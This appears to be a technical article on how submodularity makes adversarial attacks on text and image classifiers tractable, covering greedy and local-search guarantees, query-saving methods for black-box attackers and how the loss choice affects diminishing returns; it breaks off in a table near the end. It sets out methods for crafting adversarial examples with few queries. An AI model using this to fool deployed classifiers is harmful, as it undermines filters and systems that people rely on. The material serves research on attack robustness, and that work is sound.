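# Submodularity and adversarial attacks: why diminishing returns make attack losses tractable, and where they fail to appear

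## Adversarial attack as a choice of which parts of an input to change

An adversarial attack deliberately alters a machine-learning system's input or training data to make the system go wrong. Most attackers work under a limit. A spammer, for example, can reword only so much of an email before it stops making sense, so they must choose which words to change. Submodularity is the property of diminishing returns, meaning that each change adds no more to the attack than it would have added earlier. When an attack has this property and extra changes never weaken it, a search that takes the best single change at every step comes provably close to the best possible attack. Without diminishing returns, two changes that achieve nothing separately may succeed together, and a step-by-step search can miss them.

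### The vocabulary of attacks

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The sample normally stays close enough to the original that a person would still classify it correctly. Early cases in 2004 involved spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently found a way to build adversarial examples for neural networks using gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input value.

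In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, such as having a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and so can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the output, which may be a confidence score for each class or just the winning label. Queries take time and often money, so black-box attacks have a query budget, and NIST names the number of queries as the main difficulty of the black-box setting. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, estimate that computing a gradient pixel by pixel takes roughly half a million queries for an image of moderate size.

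The attack objective is the quantity that the attacker tries to increase. For a targeted attack, it can be the probability that the model assigns to the target class. For an untargeted attack, it is usually the loss on the true class, where loss is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. An attack is then an optimisation problem in which the attacker maximises the objective within a limit on how much the input may change.

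Images suit gradient methods because pixel values vary continuously. Words are discrete, so an attacker on text has to choose among whole substitutions, such as "brunch" for "lunch". Even for images, an attacker can replace the continuous problem with a discrete one.

### Two ways to write an attack as a set function

A set function assigns a number to every subset of a fixed collection of items, called the ground set. For an attack, the items are the possible changes to the input, and the number is the value of the attack objective when the changes in the subset are made.

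Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, define the problem for discrete inputs. Each word in a text has a short list of permitted substitutes. In their example, "I like to eat lunch in this cafe", six of the eight words can change. "Like" may become "fancy", "love" or "adore", and "eat" may become "have" or "get". One possible result is "I love to have brunch in this eatery". Even this short sentence has 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 1,296 versions, counting the original.

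The ground set is the set of word positions. For a set S of positions,

f(S) = the highest target-class score that the attacker can reach by replacing only words in S,

and the attacker looks for the S that maximises f(S) while containing at most m positions. Such a limit on the number of items is a cardinality constraint.

This f is monotone, meaning that it never decreases when items are added to the set. This follows from the definition of f and holds for any classifier. Suppose T contains every position in S and some others. Any text that the attacker can produce by editing within S is also available within T, because the attacker can leave the extra words unchanged. The maximum over a larger collection of texts cannot be lower, so f(S) ≤ f(T). One drawback of this definition is that evaluating f(S) itself involves a search over all combinations of substitutes for the words in S.

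For images, Moon and colleagues start from a common rule: the attacker may shift each pixel value by at most a small amount ε in either direction. The permitted images form a box around the original. A linear function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, and close to the original image the loss is roughly linear. Moon and colleagues also ran a standard white-box gradient attack to convergence on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that it ended mostly at the corners. They therefore consider corners only. Every pixel moves by exactly +ε or exactly −ε, and S is the set of pixels that move up:

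F(S) = f(x + ε Σ<sub>i∈S</sub> e<sub>i</sub> − ε Σ<sub>i∉S</sub> e<sub>i</sub>).

Here x is the original image, and e<sub>i</sub> is an image with a one at pixel i and zeros elsewhere. The inner function f is now the loss on the true class for an untargeted attack, or minus the loss on the target class for a targeted one. S needs no size limit, because every pixel already moves by the permitted amount. The empty set represents the image with every pixel lowered by ε, not the original image.

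The argument for monotonicity fails under that convention. Adding a word position to S gives the attacker a new option without removing any, whereas adding a pixel to S forces that pixel up and rules out moving it down. Take a classifier of two pixels that computes the true class's probability as 1/(1 + e<sup>−(x₁+x₂)</sup>), with both pixels starting at 0, ε = 1, and the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss. When S is empty, both pixels are moved to −1 and the loss is 2.13. The loss falls to 0.69 with one pixel in S and to 0.13 with both, so each addition makes the attack worse. In a real network, some pixels help the attacker when they go up and others when they go down, so F can rise and fall as pixels are added, and a search has to be able to remove them again.

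### How hard the choice is

A 100-word text has about 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> subsets of 10 words. At a million evaluations a second, checking one text for each subset would take about 200 days. Lei and colleagues allowed up to 15 substitutes per word in their experiments. If every word has 15, there are about 10<sup>25</sup> distinct texts with ten replaced words. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. This gives 3,072 positions and 2<sup>3,072</sup> possible sets S.

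A problem can have many possible answers and still be easy to solve. A list of 100 names has far more than 10<sup>25</sup> orderings, yet a computer alphabetises it instantly. Lei and colleagues show that the text attack is hard in a stricter sense by reducing subset sum to it. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target W. It is NP-complete, so an algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size) would also solve a huge family of other difficult problems. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

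The reduction encodes each number in the embedding of a word, the vector that represents the word in the classifier. Let the original embedding of word i be the number s<sub>i</sub> followed by zeros, and let every substitute have the embedding zero. Replacing a word then removes its number from the sum of the embeddings. Let the classifier's score be minus the squared distance between this sum and the target W. With the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 14 and the target 17, the best attack replaces the second and third words, which leaves 3 + 14 = 17 and gives the maximum score of 0. With the target 18, no selection fits, and the best score is −1. An algorithm that always found the best attack would therefore solve subset sum, because the best score is 0 exactly when some selection of the numbers adds up to the target.

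Lei and colleagues conclude that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for some convex classifiers. The squared distance in their proof is convex, but the proof requires the attacker to minimise it, while the formula in their appendix maximises it. With the sign corrected, the reduction works, but the score to be maximised is concave. The attacker in the reduction can replace any number of words, so the problem is hard because of how the words combine, even without a limit on replacements.

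NP-hardness means that, on the usual assumption that P ≠ NP, no fast method can find the best attack on every classifier. Particular classifiers may still have a structure that makes the search easier. The simplest such structure is additivity. If each replacement contributed a fixed amount to the score, the attacker could rank the words by their contributions and take the top m. Lei and colleagues prove that the problem takes this form when the classifier is replaced by a linear approximation at the original text. However, this approximation holds only near the original text, and the embeddings of two synonyms can be far apart.

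### Diminishing returns

Diminishing returns is a weaker demand than additivity. The central quantity is the marginal gain, the increase in a set function when one item v joins a set S:

f(v | S) = f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S).

A function is modular if the gain from adding each item is the same whatever else is in the set. Its value is then a constant plus a sum of fixed contributions, one for each item in the set. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) compares the role of modular functions among set functions to that of linear functions among continuous functions. A function is submodular if an item's gain never grows as the set grows, and supermodular if it never shrinks. Modular functions satisfy both conditions.

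*Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) illustrates the difference with the price a person would pay for drinks in the morning. Coffee is worth less to someone who already has tea, which is a submodular relation. Milk and coffee are worth more together than the sum of their separate prices, which is a supermodular relation. A function that mixes these relations, as this price function does, belongs to none of the three classes, because each definition must hold for every subset.

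The standard example of a submodular function is coverage. Suppose a phone company can build three masts to serve six villages. Mast A reaches villages 1, 2, 3 and 4, mast B reaches 3, 4 and 5, and mast C reaches 5 and 6. The value of a set of masts is the number of villages that at least one of them reaches.

| Masts already built | Villages covered without B | Villages covered with B | Marginal gain of B |
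|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| A and C | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Mast B always reaches the same three villages, but adding it increases coverage less when other masts already reach some of them. Coverage is also monotone, since adding a mast never disconnects a village.

Submodularity has many equivalent definitions; *Sum of Squares Submodularity* (2025) lists seven. Lei and colleagues use three of them:

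- **Diminishing returns.** If X is a subset of Y and v is outside Y, then f(v | X) ≥ f(v | Y). For mast B, with X = {A} and Y = {A, C}, this reads 1 ≥ 0.
- **Union and intersection.** For any sets S and T, f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T). With S = {A, B} and T = {A, C}, the left side is 5 + 6 = 11 and the right side is 6 + 4 = 10.
- **Pairs.** For any set X and two items v and w outside it, f(X ∪ {v}) + f(X ∪ {w}) ≥ f(X ∪ {v, w}) + f(X). With X = {C} and the masts A and B, 6 + 4 = 10 is at least 6 + 2 = 8.

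Bilmes gives a short proof that the first two forms are equivalent. Setting S = X ∪ {v} and T = Y in the union form and rearranging gives diminishing returns. For the other direction, the proof adds the items that are in S but not in T one at a time to both S ∩ T and T. Each item adds at least as much to the smaller set as to the larger, so summing these gains gives the union form. The pairs form is the most convenient to check by computer, because it compares sets that differ by one or two items. Three masts require six such inequalities, and all six hold here.

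Monotonicity concerns the sign of the gains and submodularity concerns their trend, so a function can have one property without the other. Moon and colleagues use the two-pixel classifier from above with the signs of both weights reversed. Raising either pixel now increases the loss, so F is monotone. But F is not submodular, because raising the second pixel adds 0.57 to the loss on its own and 1.43 after the first has been raised. Reversing the sign of only one weight makes F submodular but not monotone. Whether an objective has diminishing returns can therefore depend on which direction of change counts as "chosen".

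Submodularity can also fail for text. *Learning with Submodular Functions* points out that the larger of two submodular functions need not be submodular, and Lei and colleagues' f is a maximum over substitutes. Suppose that the score counts how many of three features p, q and r an edited text triggers. Word 1 has two substitutes, one that triggers p and q and another that triggers r, while word 2 can trigger only p and word 3 only q. If the attacker can edit only word 1, the score is 2, and adding word 3 leaves it at 2. If the attacker can edit words 1 and 2, the score is also 2, but adding word 3 raises it to 3, because the attacker can switch word 1 to the substitute that triggers r. The gain from word 3 has grown from 0 to 1, which violates diminishing returns even though the score only counts the features triggered. This problem does not arise if the items of the ground set are individual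 substitutions and the attacker may pick at most one per word, which is called a partition matroid constraint.

For a monotone submodular objective under a cardinality constraint, the greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the item with the largest marginal gain, reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible value. Lei and colleagues argue that two simplified kinds of text classifier give attack objectives of this type. But a neural network's score is rarely a simple count of items covered, and two changes made together may raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects as easily as by less. This leaves open the question of when an attack objective behaves like coverage.

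## What greedy and local search guarantee for submodular functions

In 1978, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved the 63% guarantee for greedy search on every monotone submodular function under a limit on the number of items. The guarantee applies to an attack on any classifier if the attack objective is monotone and submodular. It also depends on the attacker's constraints, and a small change to them can lower the guaranteed percentage or remove the guarantee.

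### How greedy search closes the gap

Suppose that greedy search starts from the empty set and runs for k steps. Let S<sub>i</sub> be its set after i steps, and let O be a best possible set of at most k items. The proof, which Buchbinder and Feldman (2017), in *Submodular Functions Maximization Problems*, set out in a few lines, compares S<sub>i</sub> with O at every step:

1. Because f is monotone, f(O) ≤ f(S<sub>i</sub> ∪ O).
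2. Adding the items of O to S<sub>i</sub> one at a time leads to S<sub>i</sub> ∪ O. Because f is submodular, no item gains more along the way than it would gain if it joined S<sub>i</sub> directly. So f(S<sub>i</sub> ∪ O) is at most f(S<sub>i</sub>) plus the sum of the gains f(v | S<sub>i</sub>) over the items v in O.
3. O has at most k items, and none of them has a larger gain than the item that greedy adds next. The sum is therefore at most k times greedy's next gain.

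Put together, these steps give

f(S<sub>i+1</sub>) − f(S<sub>i</sub>) ≥ (f(O) − f(S<sub>i</sub>)) / k.

Each greedy step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best value and so leaves at most a share 1 − 1/k of it. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)<sup>k</sup> of the original gap remains, and

f(S<sub>k</sub>) − f(∅) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)<sup>k</sup>] × (f(O) − f(∅)).

The factor in square brackets is 75% for two items, 67.2% for five and 65.1% for ten. It keeps falling as k grows, but never below 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

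The same inequality applies when greedy search runs for more than k steps. After twenty steps, at most 0.9<sup>20</sup> of the gap to the best ten-item set remains, so an attacker who makes twenty greedy changes gets at least 87.8% of the gain of the best attack with ten changes.

Greedy can do as badly as the formula allows. Suppose a phone company can afford two masts to serve eight villages. The western mast reaches villages 1 to 4, the eastern mast reaches 5 to 8, and the central mast reaches 3 to 6. Each reaches four villages, so greedy may start with the central one. Either of the others then adds only two villages, for a total of six, while the western and eastern masts together reach all eight.

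| Step | Greedy's choice | Villages covered | Gap to the best pair | Smallest gain the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 8 | – |
| 1 | Central | 4 | 4 | 8/2 = 4 |
| 2 | Western | 6 | 2 | 4/2 = 2 |

The western and eastern masts together cover all eight villages, so greedy ends with exactly 75% of the best value. Greedy can fall short even without the tie at the start. If the central mast also reached a ninth village, greedy would have to take it first and would end with seven villages when eight are possible. Similar examples exist for every k.

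### Why no fast search can promise more

One way to improve on greedy is to try every possible start. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, study a family of algorithms that go through all sets of q items and complete each one greedily. The guarantee rises to

1 − ((k − q)/k) × ((k − q − 1)/(k − q))<sup>k−q</sup>.

For ten changes, running greedy from every possible first item (q = 1) raises the guarantee from 65.1% to 68.8%. With n = 100 items to choose from, plain greedy needs 955 evaluations of the objective, and the improved version needs about 90 times as many. Nemhauser and Wolsey prove that no algorithm with the same order of computation, n<sup>q+1</sup>, has a better guarantee.

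Buchbinder and Feldman explain the limit with a construction that hides the best set. It has n groups of t items each, shuffled so that nobody can tell which group an item belongs to, and a searcher chooses t items. The value of the chosen set is 1 minus the product, over all groups, of the share of each group's items left out. Choosing one complete group gives the full value of 1, since the share left out of that group is zero, while spreading the t choices evenly over all groups gives 1 − (1 − 1/n)<sup>n</sup>, which approaches 1 − 1/e as n grows.

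A searcher who doesn't know the groups will almost always query sets spread nearly evenly across them. After a small adjustment to the function, the value of such a set depends only on its size, so it gives no information about the groups. For large t, a polynomial number of queries is therefore too few to find a set much better than an evenly spread one.

This argument needs no unproven assumption about complexity, but it applies only to searchers who learn about the function through its values, as a black-box attacker does. A white-box attacker might read the hidden groups off the model's parameters. For coverage functions, *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (Feige, 1998) shows that if P ≠ NP, even a searcher who knows the full contents of every set can't get a better guarantee in polynomial time. No polynomial-time algorithm for choosing k sets to cover as many points as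 possible guarantees more than 1 − 1/e + ε of the best coverage, for any ε above zero.

Both results concern the hardest functions in a class, so greedy may still find the best attack on a particular classifier.

### One substitute per word

The rule that each word gets at most one substitute is a partition matroid constraint. A matroid is a family of permitted sets in which every subset of a permitted set is also permitted. In addition, whenever one permitted set is smaller than another, you can add some item from the larger set to the smaller one and still have a permitted set. A limit of k items is also a matroid constraint, and so is the combined rule "one substitute per word and at most m edited words".

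The proof of the 63% factor fails here at its third step, which assumes that greedy can still choose any item of the best set O. Once greedy has chosen a substitute for a word, it can no longer choose a different one for that word.

For example, a text might have two editable words and a score that counts how many of the features x and y the edited text triggers. Word 1 can be replaced with a, which triggers x, or b, which triggers y. Word 2 can be replaced only with c, which triggers x. Each substitution initially adds 1 to the score, so greedy may choose a. It then cannot use b, and c adds nothing because the text already triggers x. Greedy ends with a score of 1, while b and c together score 2. Buchbinder and Feldman use the same structure to show that the guarantee can be no better than 1/2, and they note that a tiny bonus for a would break the tie and force greedy to choose it.

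Greedy does always reach half of the best gain if the objective is monotone and submodular. Pair each substitution o in the best attack with the substitution g that greedy made in the same word. When greedy chose g, the word was still unedited and o was available, so g gained at least as much as o would have gained then. By submodularity, that is at least as much as o would add to greedy's final set S. Summing over all words gives

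f(S) − f(∅) ≥ f(S ∪ O) − f(S) ≥ f(O) − f(S),

and rearranging shows that greedy's gain is at least half of the best gain.

This proof does not depend on the order in which greedy visits the words. If there is no limit on the number of edited words, an attacker can therefore go through the text from left to right, keeping the best substitute for each word, and the 1/2 guarantee still holds. For 100 words with 15 substitutes each, this takes 1,500 evaluations, whereas choosing the best substitution in the whole text at every step takes 75,750.

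Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) prove more generally that greedy guarantees 1/(P + 1) of the best value when a set must satisfy P matroid constraints at once, and that this factor is tight. An attacker who allows only one substitute per word and also forbids using the same new word twice has two separate matroid constraints, so the guarantee drops to 1/3.

Continuous greedy, which Buchbinder and Feldman credit to Călinescu and colleagues, restores the factor 1 − 1/e. It avoids committing to a substitution too early by keeping a probability for every substitute, starting at zero. In each round, it estimates how much the expected score would rise if a given substitute became certain, then raises the probability of the best substitute for each word by a small step. When the steps add up to 1, the attacker draws one substitute per word according to the probabilities.

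In the two-word example, let each step be 0.1 and suppose that the first round picks a and c. The text now has some chance of triggering x, so raising a's probability to 1 would add only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while raising b's to 1 would still add 1. Every later round therefore picks b and c. The final probabilities are 0.1 for a, 0.9 for b and 1 for c, with an expected score of 1.9. Continuous greedy needs many queries, since it estimates each expected score by averaging over many random texts. It is also randomized. *Deterministic Algorithm and Faster Algorithm for Submodular Maximization* (2024) proposes a better deterministic method and reports that earlier ones guaranteed a ratio of only 0.5008, barely above plain greedy.

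Research on attacks has not always distinguished the two factors. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, formulate word substitution as maximisation under a partition matroid constraint, but cite the factor 1 − 1/e for the conventional greedy algorithm. That factor applies when the only constraint is a limit on the number of items, whereas the factor for greedy over a general matroid is 1/2 (Naor, *Submodular Maximization*).

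### Objectives that fall when changes are added

All the proofs so far use monotonicity. Lei and colleagues' text objective is monotone, but Moon and colleagues' image objective is not. A score over individual substitutions is also not monotone when some substitutes make the target class less likely.

Greedy has no constant-factor guarantee for such functions, even when they are submodular. Buchbinder and Feldman give an example with ten possible changes. Each of the first nine adds 1 to the score, but any set containing the tenth scores 2, regardless of what else is in it. Greedy picks the tenth change first, because it gains 2 and the others gain 1. Nothing can then improve the score, although the other nine changes together score 9. With 100 changes, greedy would get 2 out of a possible 99.

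Local search can also remove items. Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák (2009) use it for the first algorithms with a constant guarantee for non-negative submodular functions that need not be monotone. Their deterministic local search adds and removes single items as long as doing so improves the value, then returns the better of its set S and the complement V \ S (all items outside S). This guarantees 1/3 of the best value.

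The reason for checking the complement appears in the proof. When no single addition or removal improves S, submodularity implies that no superset or subset of S is better than S. For a best set C, this gives f(S ∪ C) ≤ f(S) and f(S ∩ C) ≤ f(S). The union-and-intersection form of submodularity gives two more inequalities:

- f(S ∪ C) + f(V \ S) ≥ f(V) + f(C \ S)
- f(S ∩ C) + f(C \ S) ≥ f(C) + f(∅)

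Adding them and dropping the non-negative terms f(V) and f(∅) leaves 2f(S) + f(V \ S) ≥ f(C), so S or its complement has at least a third of the best value. In the bait example, local search also stops at the tenth change, but the complement contains the other nine and scores 9. For Moon and colleagues' images, taking the complement reverses the direction of every pixel's change.

Random choices can give a better factor. Double greedy, by Buchbinder and colleagues, starts with an empty set X and a set Y of all items, and goes through the items once. For each item, it computes the gain a from adding the item to X and the gain b from removing it from Y, counting negative gains as zero. It adds the item to X with probability a/(a + b) and otherwise removes it from Y. If both gains are zero, it adds the item to X. At the end, X and Y are the same set.

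The proof changes the best set one item at a time to match double greedy's decisions. Each change lowers the set's value by at most ab/(a + b) in expectation, while the combined value of X and Y rises by an average of (a² + b²)/(a + b). Since 2ab ≤ a² + b², the expected loss is at most half of the expected rise. Summing over all items shows that the final set has at least half of the best value in expectation. In the bait example, double greedy finds the best set if the bait, which is the tenth change, comes last, but if it comes first, a is 2 and b is 7, so the method rejects it with probability 7/9 and scores 7.4 on average. Double greedy needs about 6,100 queries for an image with 3,072 pixel values.

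*A Deterministic Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions* (Dobzinski and Mor, 2015) describes 1/2 as the best possible approximation factor for this problem. Only randomised algorithms reached it then, but Buchbinder and Feldman have since found a deterministic one that also does.

When the attacker can also make at most k changes, Random Greedy avoids bait by picking at random among the k items with the largest gains. A variant of continuous greedy handles matroid constraints. The table lists these factors with the earlier ones, and its last column gives an upper bound on the share of the optimum that any algorithm with polynomially many queries can guarantee.

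| Objective | Limit on the attacker | Guarantee | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | At most k items | Greedy: 1 − 1/e | 1 − 1/e |
| Monotone | One item per group | Greedy: 1/2; continuous greedy: 1 − 1/e | 1 − 1/e |
| Not monotone | None | Local search: 1/3; double greedy: 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Not monotone | At most k items | Random Greedy: 1/e (about 0.37) | 0.491 |
| Not monotone | General matroid | Measured continuous greedy: about 1/e | 0.478 |

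The factors for non-monotone functions also hold only if the function is never negative. *Submodular Maximization by Simulated Annealing* (2010) points out that without this condition, even deciding whether the maximum is above zero takes exponentially many queries, so no approximation is possible. Moon and colleagues deal with negative values by adding a constant to the objective, which they call a standard trick, but the constant weakens the guarantee. Suppose a targeted attack maximises minus the loss, and this value lies between −10 and −0.5. After adding 10, the best value is 9.5. A third of that is about 3.2, which corresponds to −6.8 on the original scale. An attacker who doesn't know the minimum might add 20 to be safe. A third of 19.5 is 6.5, which corresponds to −13.5, and every possible attack is better than that.

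Non-monotone functions also cause a problem for a guarantee that Liu and colleagues claim for text attacks. Their local search can insert a substitute, delete one (which restores the original word) or exchange one for another. They claim that it reaches at least 1/3 of the best value for any submodular objective, and at least 1/2 if some word has more than two substitutes. The 1/2 bound is correct for monotone objectives, because once the search stops, swapping in the best attack's substitute for any one word doesn't raise the objective. Summing this over all words gives the same bound as for greedy.

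The claim is false for non-monotone objectives. Suppose each of the ten changes in the bait example is a substitute for a different word, and every word has two more substitutes that have no effect. The search first inserts the bait, which scores 2. No insertion, deletion or exchange then improves the score, so the search stops at 2, although 9 is possible. The complement is not a valid alternative, because it contains several substitutes for the same word.

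The mistake comes from a convention in Liu and colleagues' proof, which gives the value zero to every set that contains two substitutes for the same word. Suppose a word has the substitutes a, b and c. Adding b to {a} reduces the score to zero, but adding b to {a, c} changes nothing, since that set already has the value zero. The gain from b therefore rises from negative to zero as the set grows, so the function in the proof is not submodular even when the original objective is.

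### Minimising is easier than maximising

An algorithm can find the exact minimum of a submodular function in polynomial time if there are no constraints. *Greedy Maximization of Submodular Functions* (Rolnick and Weed, 2014) uses cuts to show how minimization differs from maximization. When the nodes of a network are divided into two groups, the number of edges between the groups is a submodular function of either group. Finding the smallest cut between two given nodes is easy, but finding the largest cut is NP-hard.

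This matters for attacks because negating a supermodular function makes it submodular. If an objective has increasing returns and the attacker can make any number of changes, the attacker can find the best attack exactly by minimising the negated function. Moon and colleagues' image problem has no size limit, so this method would solve it exactly if F were supermodular, as it is in their two-pixel example.

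This advantage disappears when the number of changes is limited. For example, choosing the k people in a social network with the most friendships among themselves is an NP-hard case of maximising a supermodular function. Greedy has no basis for its first choice, because any one person alone adds no friendships. Increasing returns are therefore a serious obstacle mainly for attackers who can make only a few changes, as is usual with text.

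### The fewest changes that reach a threshold

Often an attacker has no fixed budget and wants to cross a decision threshold with as few changes as possible. Let τ be the threshold and k* the size of the smallest set that reaches it. The attacker doesn't know k*, but can still run greedy by adding items until the score reaches τ.

Capping a monotone submodular function at τ keeps it monotone and submodular. The earlier inequality then applies with k* in place of k, so each greedy step closes at least 1/k* of the remaining distance to the threshold. If the objective counts whole units and starts Q > 1 units below the threshold, less than one unit remains after k* ln Q steps, rounded up, which means greedy has reached the threshold. For example, if three changes can cover a distance of 100 units, greedy needs at most 14 changes.

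In 1982, Wolsey proved a sharper bound in which the logarithm depends on the largest gain of any single item instead of the whole distance. If that gain is d units, greedy uses at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d times as many items as necessary, which is no more than 1 + ln d. If no item gains more than one unit, the factor is 1 and greedy is exact. *Set Cover / Wolsey's generalization*, from algnotes, gives the example of the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network.

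Feige shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a cover of n points with fewer than (1 − ε) ln n times the smallest number of sets, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial time. Moshkovitz (2015) showed that assuming P ≠ NP is enough if a certain conjecture holds, and Dinur and Steurer proved the part of the conjecture that this result needs.

The argument for crossing the threshold exactly requires a score that counts whole units, so it doesn't carry over to most classifiers, which output probabilities. Suppose the score starts at 0.10, the threshold is 0.50, and three changes are enough to reach it. Each greedy step leaves at most two thirds of the remaining distance to the threshold. After ten steps, the score is within 0.007 of the threshold, but this bound alone never guarantees that the score reaches it. An attacker who wants guaranteed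 success would have to aim for a somewhat higher score and accept more changes.

### Ways to save queries

Plain greedy measures the gain of every remaining item at every step. A black-box attacker needs many queries to do this, since each measurement requires one. Moon and colleagues use fewer queries with a method that Minoux published in 1978, often called lazy greedy. It stores the last measured gain of every item in a list sorted from largest to smallest. At each step, it first remeasures the top item. If the new gain is still at least as large as the next stored value, the method adds the item without measuring any others. If not, it moves the item down the list and measures the new top item.

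Suppose the stored gains are 0.20 for item a, 0.15 for b and 0.05 for c. The method measures a again and finds its gain is now 0.17. Under submodularity, the current gains of b and c cannot exceed their stored values, so a must be the best choice. The method uses one query where plain greedy would use three, and both give the same result apart from ties.

Without submodularity, the stored values may no longer be upper bounds. An item added since b's value was stored may have raised b's gain to, say, 0.40. Lazy greedy would still choose a without detecting the error. The image objective in Moon and colleagues' attack is not submodular, so their lazy search can add different pixels from those a full greedy search would add.

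Even under submodularity, lazy greedy may have to measure every item at every step in the worst case, although Moon and colleagues cite several applications in which it was orders of magnitude faster. Stochastic greedy draws a random sample of (n/k) ln(1/ε) items at each step and adds the best one, so its total number of queries is fixed at about n ln(1/ε), regardless of k. Buchbinder and Feldman, who call it Sample Greedy, prove that for a monotone submodular function it reaches at least 1 − 1/e − ε of the best value on average.

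The method works because greedy only needs to find one of the k items with the largest gains often enough, and a sample of this size misses all of them with probability at most ε. With 1,000 items, 50 changes and ε = 0.05, each sample has 60 items. The search needs 3,000 queries instead of about 48,800, and the guarantee drops from 63% to 58%. Stochastic greedy also recomputes the gain of every item it samples, so it avoids the errors lazy greedy can make by relying on outdated gains when returns increase. Its guarantee still requires submodularity.

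### From a share of the gain to a successful attack

An approximation factor describes how much of the best possible gain a search is guaranteed to achieve. An attack succeeds only when the score crosses a threshold, so a search can achieve most of the gain and still fail. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.10, and the best attack within the limit raises it to 0.70, a gain of 0.60. Greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63.2% of that gain, which would raise the probability to about 0.48. The classifier's decision changes at 0.50, so the best attack succeeds but greedy search may not.

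The exact formula gives a slightly stronger guarantee when the attacker can make only a few changes. With five changes, the guaranteed probability is 0.503, just enough to succeed. With six, it is 0.499, which is just too low. For larger budgets, the general factor guarantees that greedy succeeds only if the best attack reaches about 0.73. With one substitute per word, greedy is guaranteed only half the gain, so the best attack would have to reach 0.90.

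These are worst-case guarantees, and greedy often does better. They apply only to changes in the ground set, so if the list of substitutes omits the word that would fool the classifier, no search over the list will find it, whatever its approximation factor. Defenders can also use the inequality, since a small greedy gain limits what the best attack can achieve.

The guarantee also depends on the scale on which the attacker measures the score. In the same example, where the probability can rise from 0.10 to 0.70, the attacker could instead maximise the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities. The log-odds start at −2.20 and can reach 0.85. If they are submodular, greedy is guaranteed to achieve 63.2% of this rise and reach at least −0.27. This is a probability of 0.43, compared with the 0.48 guaranteed on the probability scale. The best attack is the same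 on both scales, but an objective can have diminishing returns on only one of them.

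## How the choice of loss decides whether returns diminish

An attacker can measure progress by the target class's probability, by the logarithm of that probability or by the loss on the true class. With two classes, all three rise and fall together, because each is an increasing function of the log-odds. But they curve differently, and this curvature alone can make an objective submodular, supermodular or neither, even when the classifier simply adds up the effects of the changes.

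### A curve applied to a sum

Suppose that change i contributes a fixed amount w<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0 to a total, and that the objective is a function φ of this total:

f(S) = φ(Σ<sub>i∈S</sub> w<sub>i</sub>).

If φ is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, then f is submodular. *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection* (2026) gives a short proof. Let A be a subset of B, let their totals be a and b, and let a new change contribute w. No contribution is negative, so a ≤ b. The new change gains φ(a + w) − φ(a) when it joins A and φ(b + w) − φ(b) when it joins B. Both gains are the rise of φ over an interval of length w. The interval for B starts at b, which is at least a, and the slope of φ never increases, so the gain for B is no larger.

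If φ is convex, its slope never decreases, so the inequality reverses and f is supermodular. If φ is a straight line, f is modular. If φ is also increasing, f is monotone.

Bilmes and Bai (2017), in *Deep Submodular Functions*, study sums of such concave functions and show how wide a range of functions these sums include. The phone mast example is one such sum. Each village contributes min(count, 1), where count is the number of masts that reach it, so its contribution rises from 0 to 1 with the first mast and then stays flat. Another example is the chance that at least one of several independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 50% chance, the first adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125.

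The proof uses the assumption of non-negative contributions twice, first to show that a ≤ b and then to ensure that the new change does not decrease φ's argument. With mixed signs, the rule fails. Suppose the objective is the logarithm of the target's probability and the log-odds are −2. A change that adds 1 to the log-odds gains 0.81. If a harmful change has already lowered the log-odds to −3, the same helpful change gains 0.92. In general, when φ is strictly concave, two changes with the same sign have diminishing returns together, and two changes with opposite signs have increasing returns. When φ is strictly convex, the reverse holds.

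Whether mixed signs occur depends on the ground set. In the text objective of Lei and colleagues, the attacker can always keep the original word, so with a linear classifier no position contributes less than zero. In the image objective of Moon and colleagues, raising a pixel that should be lowered contributes a negative amount. The attacker could fix this by counting "down" as the chosen state for those pixels. In *Finding Submodularity Hidden in Symmetric Difference*, Nakashima, Yamauchi and colleagues (2017) study this kind of relabelling for general set functions and ask how to find a suitable one from function values alone. Relabelling can destroy submodularity as well as reveal it. For a linear classifier, the attacker can find a suitable relabelling by comparing each pixel's two states, but knowing every pixel's helpful direction already gives the best attack.

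### One attack under four losses

In this example, a linear classifier has two classes. The target's log-odds start at −2, and each of four changes adds 1. The gains below are calculated from the logistic formula p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), where z is the log-odds and p is the target's probability. They were not measured on a trained network.

| Objective | First change | Second | Third | Fourth | Type |
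|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Modular |
| Target log-probability, log p | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.19 | Submodular |
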